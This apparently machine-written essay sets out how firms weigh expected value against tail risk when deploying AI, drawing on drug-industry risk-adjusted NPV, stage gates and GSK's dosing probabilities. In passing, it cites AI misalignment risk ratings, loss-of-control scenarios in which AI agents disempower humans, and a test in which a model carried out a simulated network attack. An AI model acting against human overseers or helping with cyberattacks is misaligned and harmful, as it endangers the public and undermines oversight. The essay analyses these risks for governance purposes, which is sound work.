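# How firms weigh expected value against tail risk when deciding whether to deploy AI

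## The decision to deploy and the risks it carries

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide when to deploy a system and who can use it. Deployment usually brings a commercial gain and some minor problems. The most capable systems also carry a small chance of very severe harm, much of which would fall on people who never chose to use them. Drug companies have formal methods for weighing a likely gain against the chance of failure, but it is disputed whether such methods can account for a small chance of disaster.

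Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, had to make such a choice in June 2026. Its new Mythos class of models was much better than earlier ones at finding weaknesses in software, and the company had at first thought the class too dangerous to release, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Withholding it meant forgoing the income from the most capable model Anthropic had ever been able to sell. Selling it to everyone without restriction would have brought in that income, but with a small chance that a buyer would use the model for a devastating cyberattack. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the middle course the company took. Anthropic offered the public a version called Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads), with safeguards that pass questions on risky topics to a weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders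 and infrastructure providers got the same model, under the name Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but some of the requests they caught were harmless.

Firms must decide whether to deploy each new model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2, at a lower price, on 9 November. It said in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that safeguards allowed it to offer Fable 5.2 to all users. Three weeks later, it delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and on alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend), according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Caution may therefore cost a firm less than one would expect, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

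### The terms and the arithmetic

*Deployment* means making an AI system available for use by a company's own staff, selected customers or the public. These groups differ most in scale of use. A dangerous failure that occurs once in ten million sessions would occur about once a decade if staff run a million sessions a year, and about a hundred times a year if the public runs a billion.

An example with invented figures makes the other terms easier to grasp. Suppose a release will earn its developer $1 billion whatever else happens. There is a 1 in 100 chance that misuse of the model does $2 billion of damage, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it does $180 billion.

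*Expected harm* is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, summed over all the possible harms. For example, a 1% chance of a $2 billion harm and a 0.1% chance of a $180 billion harm give an expected harm of 0.01 × $2 billion + 0.001 × $180 billion = $200 million.

*Expected value* is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Net of damage, the three outcomes are worth $1 billion, −$1 billion and −$179 billion. The expected value of the release is therefore 0.989 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 − 0.001 × 179 = $0.8 billion, which makes it a good idea by this measure.

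*Tail risk* is the risk of very unlikely and very bad outcomes, here the $180 billion case. Any one release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to that outcome, but over twenty independent releases of the same kind, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%.

A $200 million bill that was certain to arrive would have the same expected harm as this release, yet a large company could pay that bill and almost none could pay $180 billion. The result also depends on a probability that nobody can observe. If every other figure stays the same, the expected value turns negative once the chance of the disaster passes roughly one in 180. A run of safe releases would not settle whether the chance is above or below that threshold. Twenty releases in a row without a disaster would happen 98% of the time if the true chance were one in 1,000 and 82% of the time if it were one in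 100.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how developers train, test and safeguard their models. He grants that nobody can reduce the risk to "precisely zero". His point is a good one, but an expected-value calculation can account for it. In the example, a safeguard that halves the chance of the disaster removes $90 million of expected harm, so it is worth having if it costs less than that in lost sales and engineering. Knowing whether the safeguard halves the chance is harder than doing this arithmetic.

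Developers already use some of this vocabulary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a heading to the effect that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and the risk report the company published that February included a "risk-benefit determination". But the headline ratings are words, not numbers. A 2025 Anthropic assessment centred on Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A rating of "low" can't be multiplied by $180 billion, and a reader might take it to mean one in 100, which would make the imaginary release a bad bet, or one in 10,000, which would make it a good one.

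### Who decides, who gains and who can be harmed

Two kinds of firm make deployment decisions. Developers build a general-purpose model and decide whether to release it. Companies that use AI decide whether to put someone else's model to work, for instance in a bank's lending department or a hospital's records office. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, call these companies "deployers" and separate internal deployment, within the organisation, from external deployment, in products for customers or the public.

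A developer that releases a model gains revenue and a lead over its competitors. Its customers benefit too, and so may people with no connection to either. Anthropic, for example, says its Mythos models have helped defenders secure critical software. The harms can spread just as widely, as when a cyberattack carried out with a model's help cuts power to a hospital whose patients have never heard of the model. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI risk experts, who typically judged the public more vulnerable than developers to AI risks but less responsible for addressing them. On a five-point scale, they rated the vulnerability of developers, who are exposed to lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, at 3 to 4, and that of AI users and members of the public at 4 to 5. They rated the responsibility of general-purpose model developers at 4 to 5 and that of the affected public at 2 to 3.

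A company that uses AI usually faces a narrower decision than a developer does. It knows the task and roughly whom a mistake would hurt. It gains cheaper or faster work, while a failure mostly hurts its customers, its employees and people subject to its decisions. One of the panel's experts pointed out that a biased model exposes a bank to risk, but the applicant who is denied a loan is worse off. The harm to that person can be grave, but it is seldom the kind that could kill a million people, so the argument about tail risk is mostly about developers.

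Developers also use their own models, which complicates the choice between releasing and holding back. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic had a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release. In its August risk report, the company judged catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. If that is right, a developer that refuses to sell a model but keeps using it internally gives up the revenue and leaves much of this risk in place. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reports that staff at both companies fear their employers' strongest unreleased models are too unsafe to release.

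### The severe harms and how likely experts think they are

Three harms dominate the discussion. One is a large cyberattack, in which a model finds and exploits software weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them. Another is help with biological weapons. Anthropic distinguishes a model that could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon from one that could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In September 2026 it judged that Fable 5.1's underlying model had reached the lower level but not the higher. The third is loss of control, which Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes as the possibility that AI agents could work on their own to disempower humans.

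Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to estimate the probability of harms of this kind. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments continue as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

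| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, current practice | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are panel averages, and the rows cannot be added together because the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities", for example, covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes through misuse, misalignment or accident. Even with mitigations, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable, citing American dam-safety guidelines.

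There are good reasons to think the estimates are too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasting. Some nominated themselves, and a fifth of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. People who study a danger and choose to answer questions about it probably worry about it more than most. Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but much of the difference comes from definitions. One tournament set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths, while the panel's single percentage covers both a million deaths and the $100 billion criterion, which is far easier to meet. The panel's estimates may also be out of date, because the last round closed seven months before Fable 5 went on sale, when AI systems were weaker. The experts disagreed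 most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic level, which is the figure that matters here.

The estimates also cover the whole world over five years, so a company cannot apply them directly to a single release. Doing so requires an assumption about how the risk is divided among releases, which the study does not provide. If the entire 21% for weapons and cyberattacks came from 100 equally risky releases, each would carry a chance of about one in 425. With 1,000 releases, the chance would be about one in 4,200 each. In reality, some releases must be far more dangerous than others, and some of the risk has nothing to do with any release.

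### Why the drug industry is the comparison

Drug companies repeatedly make expensive decisions, on incomplete evidence, about whether to continue developing products that can kill, and they have had to make their reasoning explicit. They value projects by *risk-adjusted net present value*, which multiplies each future cost and revenue by the chance of reaching it and discounts the result to today. They also use *stage gates*, set points at which a project must show evidence before it gets more money. A regulator then reviews the product separately. Karnofsky notes that approval by the US Food and Drug Administration generally requires studies of a drug's benefits and side effects on measures chosen in advance. AI differs from drugs in ways that matter as much as the similarities. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, and a trial can count them. Karnofsky, who disclosed that he is married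 to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, wrote in 2024 that for AI risk there were no statistics from which to estimate frequency and no dangerous systems to study. If Anthropic's judgement about known weapons is right, dangerous systems now exist, but there is still no usable estimate of how often disasters occur.

### Four views of how severe harm should count

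People who have thought about this problem disagree about where the unlikely disaster belongs in the decision.

- **Severe harm as a cost.** A company should estimate the expected harm, subtract it from the expected gain along with every other cost, and go ahead if the balance is positive.
- **A limit that profit cannot offset.** A company should fix in advance how much risk is acceptable, for example through capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger added safeguards or a halt), and pursue profit only within that limit.
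- **No reliance on expected value where losses could be ruinous.** An average is a poor guide when rare extreme losses dominate it or when nobody could recover from them, so avoiding ruin has to come before maximising anything.
- **The firm's own sum leaves out most of the harm.** Whichever rule a company adopts, it will mainly count the losses that land on itself, so the correction has to come from outside, through law, liability, insurance or regulation.

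The invented release shows where the two approaches differ. Someone who counts harm as a cost approves it at one chance in 1,000 and rejects it at one in 100, so they must believe that a company can tell those two probabilities apart. Someone who wants a fixed limit doubts that it can, or holds that even if it can, $1 billion for shareholders doesn't compensate for other people's deaths. People who distrust averages also doubt the $180 billion figure, since the worst case might be ten times larger and would then outweigh the rest of the calculation. And if the developer could lose at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss at one chance in 1,000 is at most $10 million, compared with $180 million for everyone together. Competition adds to the incentive to take risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that a commercially driven race can make the risks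 more acute, and Saeri and colleagues observe that a developer that slows down for safety bears the cost itself while society at large benefits.

Some of this disagreement is about values, and data won't resolve that part. Much of the rest depends on facts: whether tests before release can detect rare, severe harms, whether the people who estimate the odds lean towards deploying, and whether companies have held back any release when it conflicted with safety.

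## How drug companies value projects and decide which to stop

A new drug goes through three phases of human trials before a regulator decides whether to approve it. Phase I mainly tests safety, traditionally in a small group of healthy volunteers. Phase II tests whether the drug works against a particular disease. Phase III tests it in larger groups of patients and against existing treatments. According to *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016), laboratory and animal work takes five and a half years, the three phases take about 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 years, and regulatory review and launch take another 18 months. The article cites an estimate of $873 million in spending for each new drug that reaches the market, including spending on drugs that fail. The estimate rises to about $1.8 billion when it also includes the return that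 the money could have earned elsewhere in the meantime.

Costs rise steeply in the later phases, so companies use stage gates instead of committing to the whole programme at the start. At each gate, managers need to know how likely the drug is to succeed and what it would be worth if it did.

### The probability of success

The probability of technical and regulatory success (PTRS) is the chance that a project passes all its remaining trials and wins approval. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, add that the drug must also meet the benchmarks its own developer has set, including commercial ones. For a drug about to enter phase II:

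PTRS = P(phase II success) × P(phase III success) × P(approval)

Each probability applies to drugs that have passed the previous step. The phase III figure, for example, is the chance of success for a drug that has already succeeded in phase II, so the probabilities can be multiplied even though the results of different phases are related. If the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, PTRS is 0.162 before phase II, 0.54 if phase II succeeds and 0.90 if phase III also succeeds.

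Past success rates give companies a starting point. The newest full set is in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline. It covers 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each one drug for one disease. The table also gives figures for 2011 to 2020 from the same database, and older ones from *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018), which traced 41,040 industry development paths, again one drug for one disease, from 2000 to 2015.

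| Step | 2014–2023 | 2011–2020 | 2000–2015 (Wong, Siah and Lo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I to phase II | 47.3% | 52.0% | 66.4% |
| Phase II to phase III | 28.0% | 28.9% | 58.3% |
| Phase III to application | 55.0% | 57.8% | 59.0%, including approval |
| Application to approval | 91.8% | 90.6% | in the row above |
| Phase I to approval | 6.7% | 7.9% | 13.8% |

Drug development probably has become harder, but much of the gap between the outer columns comes from differences in counting methods. When Wong and colleagues found a drug in phase I and phase III but saw no phase II trial, they assumed that the trial had taken place and succeeded, which raises the phase II rate. Their 13.8% is the share of development paths that ended in approval, excluding those still in progress, so it differs from the product of the three rates above it, which is about 22.8%. When they multiplied the rates for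 each phase, using only the trials they could observe, the same data gave 6.9%.

Success rates also depend on whether each drug is counted once or once for every disease it is tested against. Schuhmacher and colleagues (2025) counted each drug once at 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022. On average, 14.3% of the drugs that entered trials won a first approval, with a range from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. This kind of rate is suited to estimating the chance that a drug will ever reach the market, while a rate per disease is better for estimating its chance of approval for a particular disease, such as asthma.

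In these tables, a programme succeeds in a phase if the company moves it to the next one, so a drug that worked but was dropped for poor sales prospects counts as a failure. Chancellor calls lack of market potential a leading cause of discontinuation. He reports that the phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies now look for early signs that a drug works and drop weak ones sooner.

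Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reported in May that industry-wide success rates had not changed from the year before. At small companies that used AI in research, 75% of programmes passed phase I, a much higher rate than at similar companies that did not use it. However, the sample was small and the advantage did not carry over to phase II.

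Chancellor's overall success rates range from 4.5% for respiratory diseases to 19.1% for blood diseases, so an average over all diseases is a crude guide to any one drug. Companies therefore start with the rate for the disease and adjust it for what they know about the drug, though the people making the adjustment may want the project to continue.

### Risk-adjusted net present value

These probabilities feed into a project's risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV):

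rNPV = Σ pₜ × Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Cₜ is the money the company pays or receives in year t, with costs as negative numbers, pₜ is the chance that the project gets far enough for this to happen, and r is the discount rate. Future money is discounted because a dollar today can earn a return, which makes it worth more than a dollar in seven years. Because pₜ already includes the chance of failing a trial, a company that also raises r to allow for failed trials counts the same risk twice.

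A hypothetical drug is ready for phase II. The trial costs $60 million now and has a 0.30 chance of success. Phase III would cost $250 million in year 3 and has a 0.60 chance of success. If phase III succeeds, the chance of approval is 0.90. At launch in year 7, the drug's future profits would be worth $3,000 million. The discount rate is 10%.

| Item | Amount | Year | Chance of reaching it | Discount factor | Contribution to rNPV |
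|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase II | −$60 million | 0 | 1 | 1 | −$60 million |
| Phase III | −$250 million | 3 | 0.30 | 0.751 | −$56 million |
| Launch | +$3,000 million | 7 | 0.162 | 0.513 | +$249 million |
| **Total** | | | | | **+$133 million** |

The project has an expected value of about $133 million, although it will probably lose money. There is a 70% chance that phase II fails and the company loses $60 million, and a 13.8% chance that the drug passes phase II but fails later, which costs about $248 million in today's money. In the remaining 16.2% of cases, the company gains about $1,292 million.

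Small changes to the probabilities greatly change the project's estimated value. With Chancellor's rates for phase II, phase III and approval, the project is worth about $105 million. With the older rates from Wong and his co-authors, and everything else the same, it is worth about $360 million. A manager who took the older rates from a respected journal without checking how they accounted for missing trials would more than triple the estimate.

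In *Unleash AI's potential* (2024), the accounting firm Deloitte does a similar calculation for the industry's largest companies. It multiplies 21 years of forecast sales for each late-stage drug by the chance of success in the drug's disease area, then subtracts operating costs and tax. It compares the result with ten years of past research spending and finds the discount rate at which the two are equal, known as the internal rate of return. In the worked example, that rate would be about 26%.

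### The right to stop

The table includes only 30% of the cost of phase III, because the company will cancel the trial if phase II fails. If the company had to sign an unbreakable contract for phase III today, the full discounted cost of about $188 million would count against the project. Its value would then fall from $133 million to 249 − 60 − 188, or about $1.6 million using unrounded figures, so almost all of the project's value comes from the right to stop.

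Economists call such a right a *real option*. A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at a set price. Similarly, a company that pays for phase II can choose in year 3 whether to spend $250 million on a phase III trial. The right to choose is valuable because the company will know more by then. Here it is worth 0.70 × $188 million, or about $131 million, the expected saving from not running a large trial of a drug that doesn't work.

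The same reasoning explains why companies prefer failures to come early. Suppose that a $10 million laboratory test before phase II could identify half of the drugs that would fail in that phase and never reject a good one. The company would avoid the $60 million trial 35% of the time, for an expected saving of $21 million. After paying for the test, the project's value would rise by $11 million to $144 million, even though the chance of approval would still be 0.162. This example supports Chancellor's argument that companies should welcome an early stop as a sign of progress.

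Before phase III, the company values the project again, ignoring the $60 million it has already spent. If phase II succeeds, PTRS is 54%, launch is four years away and the project is worth about $856 million after paying for phase III. Only very bad news would justify stopping it. The project is worth continuing unless PTRS falls below about 12% or, with PTRS still at 54%, the value of the launch falls below about $680 million.

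A real option only has value if the information arrives before the company has to spend the money, and if stopping ends the loss. Both conditions usually hold for a drug in trials but may not hold for an AI system. A developer that offers a model to a few customers before releasing it to everyone gains a similar right to stop. But that right is worth little if the dangerous use would only show up among millions of users, and stopping can't undo an attack that has already happened. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't take them back.

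### Ranking projects against each other

Because money is limited, a company may not be able to fund every project with a positive rNPV. It needs to know how much value each project offers for the money it still requires, and a common measure is rNPV divided by the remaining cost. The invented drug has an expected remaining cost of $60 million plus $56 million, or $116 million, so it offers about $1.14 of rNPV for each dollar of that cost.

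Suppose a rival project has a higher rNPV, $200 million, but an expected remaining cost of $350 million, or only $0.57 of rNPV per dollar of cost. For about $350 million, the company could fund three projects like the first and gain about $399 million in rNPV. The ranking depends on how the company defines cost, though. If the company must set aside the whole phase III budget at the start, the first drug's remaining cost is $248 million and its ratio drops to 0.54, so the company must calculate the rival's cost the same way before comparing the two.

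The ratio favours projects near the end of development. Once the invented drug has passed phase II, it offers $3.43 for each further dollar, because the company has already paid for the earlier work and the drug has passed the stage where it was most likely to fail. This is reasonable when deciding where to spend the next dollar, but a company that ranked every project this way would have to set aside some money for early research, or it would run out of late-stage projects.

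Sales forecasts for the earliest drugs are so uncertain that some companies hardly use them. According to a summary of *Supporting Innovation in Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Development Decisions* (Methling, Borden and colleagues, 2022), decision makers without a good method for evaluating these projects look almost only at the probability of technical success. Bayer, the German drug company, instead adopted an approach that scores each early project on several objectives derived from its strategy.

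A good argument against ranking projects on probability alone, which Chancellor notes, is that companies that only backed likely successes would only develop close copies of existing drugs. AbbVie had the lowest success rate of the 18 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues compared in 2025, but also the most commercially successful drug. Humira, a treatment for autoimmune diseases, earned nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023. A single big success can outweigh many failures, and rNPV, unlike PTRS, accounts for that.

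### How GSK sets a probability at a gate

Historical success rates are of little use for judging a drug that no patient has taken. For these drugs GSK, the British drug company, uses a measure called the probability of pharmacological success. *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success (PoPS)* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the probability that most patients get enough of the drug's intended effect while as few as possible face a safety risk. By 2023 GSK expected project teams to plan for and assess it at every early-phase decision gate.

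To estimate the probability of pharmacological success at a given dose, a team first decides how strong the effect must be, how much exposure is too much, and what share of patients must meet each threshold. The team then uses laboratory and animal data to model how the effect changes with dose. Finally, it simulates many trials, often 1,000 trials with 1,000 virtual patients each. The patients within a trial vary to reflect differences between people's bodies. Each trial also uses different plausible values for important facts the team doesn't know, such as how much of the drug will reach the brain. The estimate is the share of trials that meet the criteria.

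Zhou, Graff and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of pharmacological success to inform compound progression decisions*, describe a case in which GSK had to choose between two compounds for a rare brain disease. The disease made a biological target in the brain 1.5 to 3 times as active as normal. A drug had to bring that activity down to normal without shutting the target off in the rest of the body, because doing so had damaged organs in animals. The team required that at least 80% of patients get the right balance and that fewer than 5% lose too much of the target's activity outside the brain.

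At their best doses, the two compounds gave the right balance to 87% and 79% of simulated patients, a small difference. On the full criteria, compound A had a 61% probability of success at 56 mg a day, while compound B never got above 21%. GSK chose compound A.

Animal toxicology experiments then raised safety concerns, which led GSK to require that patients' exposure to the drug be at least ten times lower than the exposure at the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals. At 56 mg a day, patients' exposure would have been only 3.4 times lower. The highest dose that kept the tenfold margin was 19 mg, where the probability of success was just under 1%. GSK did not take the drug into human trials.

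In this ordinary commercial process, the team looked for the best probability of success within the tenfold margin, and a larger sales forecast would not have changed the result. In terms of the four views of severe harm, the margin was a firm limit rather than a cost that enough profit could offset.

People still had to choose the limit and the criteria. If GSK had asked for the right balance in only 50% of patients, the drug would have had a 43% chance of success at the same 19 mg dose. Chen and colleagues say the company sets the safety margin according to how serious the toxicity is, whether doctors could detect and reverse it, and how relevant the animal species is to humans. They leave the minimum acceptable probability to business judgement about patients' needs, competitors and the company's appetite for investment risk.

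Another case shows how far a limit can move. A team preparing a heart drug for its first human trial used safety data from rats, dogs and monkeys, giving the most weight to the rats, and got a peak probability of about 60%. After further toxicology work, experts concluded that the problems seen in rats and dogs were unlikely to occur in people at the planned doses. The team recalculated with the monkey data alone, and the probability rose to at least 90%. The new reading of the evidence may well have been right, but it was also convenient for the team. The position paper described checking whether drugs with high scores later did well in large trials as a task for the future.

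### Where safety enters the sum

Drug companies often stop projects because of safety problems. In one analysis that Schuhmacher and colleagues cited in 2016, lack of effect accounted for 56% of failures in phases II and III, and safety accounted for 28%. A review of 142 projects at AstraZeneca found that safety was the main reason for failures before and during phase I. Any good estimate of a drug's probability of technical and regulatory success (PTRS) therefore includes the chance that the drug is toxic.

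Toxicity can also reduce sales. Suppose that the invented drug passes phase II but shows signs of liver damage in a few patients. The company lowers the chance of phase III success from 0.60 to 0.40. It also expects that, if the regulator does approve the drug, a warning on the label will cut the value at launch from $3,000 million to $2,000 million. The value at the gate is then

0.40 × 0.90 × $2,000 million / 1.1⁴ − $250 million = about $242 million

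The project's rNPV was $856 million before the liver findings. The findings lowered it by $615 million, to $241 million, but the company would still go ahead if it went by rNPV alone. The calculation doesn't count harm to patients separately, so the liver damage affects the result only through the chance of approval and the expected sales.

Suppose two drugs have the same costs, chances of approval and forecast sales, but one will kill 50 of its first million users and the other will kill none. Trials are usually too small to reveal a harm that rare, so the company would give both drugs the same rNPV. Even if it knew about the deaths, the values would differ only by the sales it expected to lose and any compensation it expected to pay.

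Companies do not always include compensation for injuries either. Deloitte lists "substantial product liability claims" among the things that could make its results wrong, alongside exchange rates and counterfeit products. It removes a drug's forecast sales when a company ends the project, but it does not subtract an expected cost for injuries.

Checks outside the rNPV calculation protect patients. Ethics committees review trials before they start, doctors monitor the volunteers, and regulators weigh benefit against harm before approval. Companies also apply limits like GSK's tenfold margin before they calculate any value. They use rNPV to help divide their research budgets among drugs that have passed those checks.

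### Why a lost investment is the worst result

A formula that counts no losses beyond the investment is good enough for ranking drug projects. In the worked example, the company can lose at most $310 million, or $248 million in today's money, however badly the drug does in trials, because it can always cancel the next phase. Leaving larger losses out of the formula doesn't distort the ranking if none of the projects can produce them.

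Large companies also benefit from having many projects. If a company develops 20 drugs like the one in the invented example, and their results are independent, it has a 97% chance of at least one approval. Failures are frequent but affordable, and results across the whole portfolio should be close enough to the average for expected value to be a sensible guide. Such a company doesn't need to give special weight to the worst case of a single project.

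Some drug finance models measure tail risk to investors, but not how many patients the drugs might injure. *The Health of Nations Fund*, a proposal for financing drug development around the world, simulates a $12.5 billion fund that pays for many drug projects. Its safest class of lenders has a 0.03% chance of not being repaid in full. When all the drugs' success probabilities are 10% lower than expected, the average annual return to shareholders falls from 12.0% to 10.3%.

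The approach starts to fail after launch, when a drug can harm far more people than it did in trials and legal claims can exceed what the company spent on development. But the harm usually builds up case by case, so doctors have a chance to report it, and withdrawing the drug prevents most further cases. A company can often handle this risk with insurance, a reserve for lawsuits and a lower sales forecast.

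AI releases do not have the same natural limit on harm. The imaginary release described earlier would earn $1 billion, with a 1 in 100 chance of $2 billion in damage and a 1 in 1,000 chance of $180 billion. If its developer valued it the way drug companies value drugs, assuming that either kind of harm would only lose it the $1 billion in revenue, the release would be worth 0.989 × $1 billion, or $989 million. Raising the chance of the $180 billion disaster to 1 in 100 would reduce that value only to $980 million. With the full damage counted, the same change would turn the earlier gain of $800 million into a loss of about $820 million.

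## The case for counting severe harm as a cost

The simplest way to adapt risk-adjusted net present value to AI releases is to subtract the expected harm to other people as one more cost.

Supporters of this approach argue that a company that deploys AI without estimating the risk of severe harm still accepts that risk, and nobody can tell how much it has accepted. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that every decision to deploy means accepting some level of risk, such as a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon with the system's help.

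### Adding a branch for disaster

Suppose a release is worth $2 billion to the developer and its customers together, and has probability p of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Its expected value is $2 billion − p × $1,000 billion. The *break-even probability*, at which this equals zero, is 0.2%.

| Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Expected value of release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
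| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | +$1.9 billion | Release |
| 1 in 500 (0.2%) | $2 billion | 0 | Either |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | −$8 billion | Hold back |

The developer only needs to know whether the probability of the disaster is above or below 1 in 500. This break-even probability is the value of the release divided by the cost of the disaster, so a disaster ten times as costly would lower it to 1 in 5,000.

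A firm can use the same calculation to compare a full release with a restricted one. Suppose that selling only to vetted customers cuts the value of the release to $0.8 billion. If it also lowers the chance of disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000, the restricted release is worth $0.8 billion − $0.5 billion, or $0.3 billion, which is better than either a full release or no release. But if the chance was already only 1 in 10,000, the firm gives up $1.2 billion to avoid at most $100 million of expected harm.

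A firm should count only the harm that its release adds. If criminals could do the same damage with a competitor's model, this *marginal risk* is smaller than the total risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that the reasoning can become circular, because each developer might behave recklessly on the grounds that its competitors will. They also want companies to state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

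### What an explicit figure makes possible

Numerical forecasts of harm are easier to improve than verbal ones because it is easier to tell when they are wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten. If damage stays flat, the forecasters know to review their estimates. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

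A company that measures both cyber and biological risk in expected deaths or dollars can also compare them and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. If it only sets a separate capability threshold for each, it may tolerate far more risk from one than from the other without noticing.

Other industries have estimated the risk of disasters that had never happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor catastrophe down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) takes that study as an inspiration but notes that the technique works best when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine might fail. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system that millions of people use for different things.

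### How to estimate the harm

The method that Murray and colleagues developed starts with scenarios. For cyberattacks, the researchers combined types of attacker, target and technique, which gave 560 possible combinations. They then used past incidents and plausibility to choose a few representative ones. For each scenario they estimate

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

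They do this first for a world without AI, then for one in which attackers have a model of a given ability. The difference between the two is the harm that AI adds.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build on this work and on that of Koessler and colleagues. One of their scenarios covers ransomware attacks on large companies, in which software locks a company's files until it pays. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion. They assume AI increases attempts by 10% and 60% of the additional attempts succeed. The added harm is therefore 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

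The 60% comes from a test in which an AI agent had to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos class, finished it in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten, and models from before April 2026 never did.

Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. They set the factor at 1 when any paying customer can use the model, and at 2 when anyone can download its weights, because users can then strip out its safeguards. When only vetted customers have access, the factor ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate buyers.

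When there is no data for an input, Murray and colleagues ask experts. One question might be how likely a criminal group would be to write a certain kind of malware if it had a model that could reliably solve a particular test problem but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and estimate again. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and runs the formula on each draw, which produces a range of results instead of a single figure.

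Each scenario takes the experts up to a month of part-time work. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with many past incidents to draw on.

### The result for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and then estimated how much harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add.

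| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | If the starting figure is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Any paying customer | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Any paying customer, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

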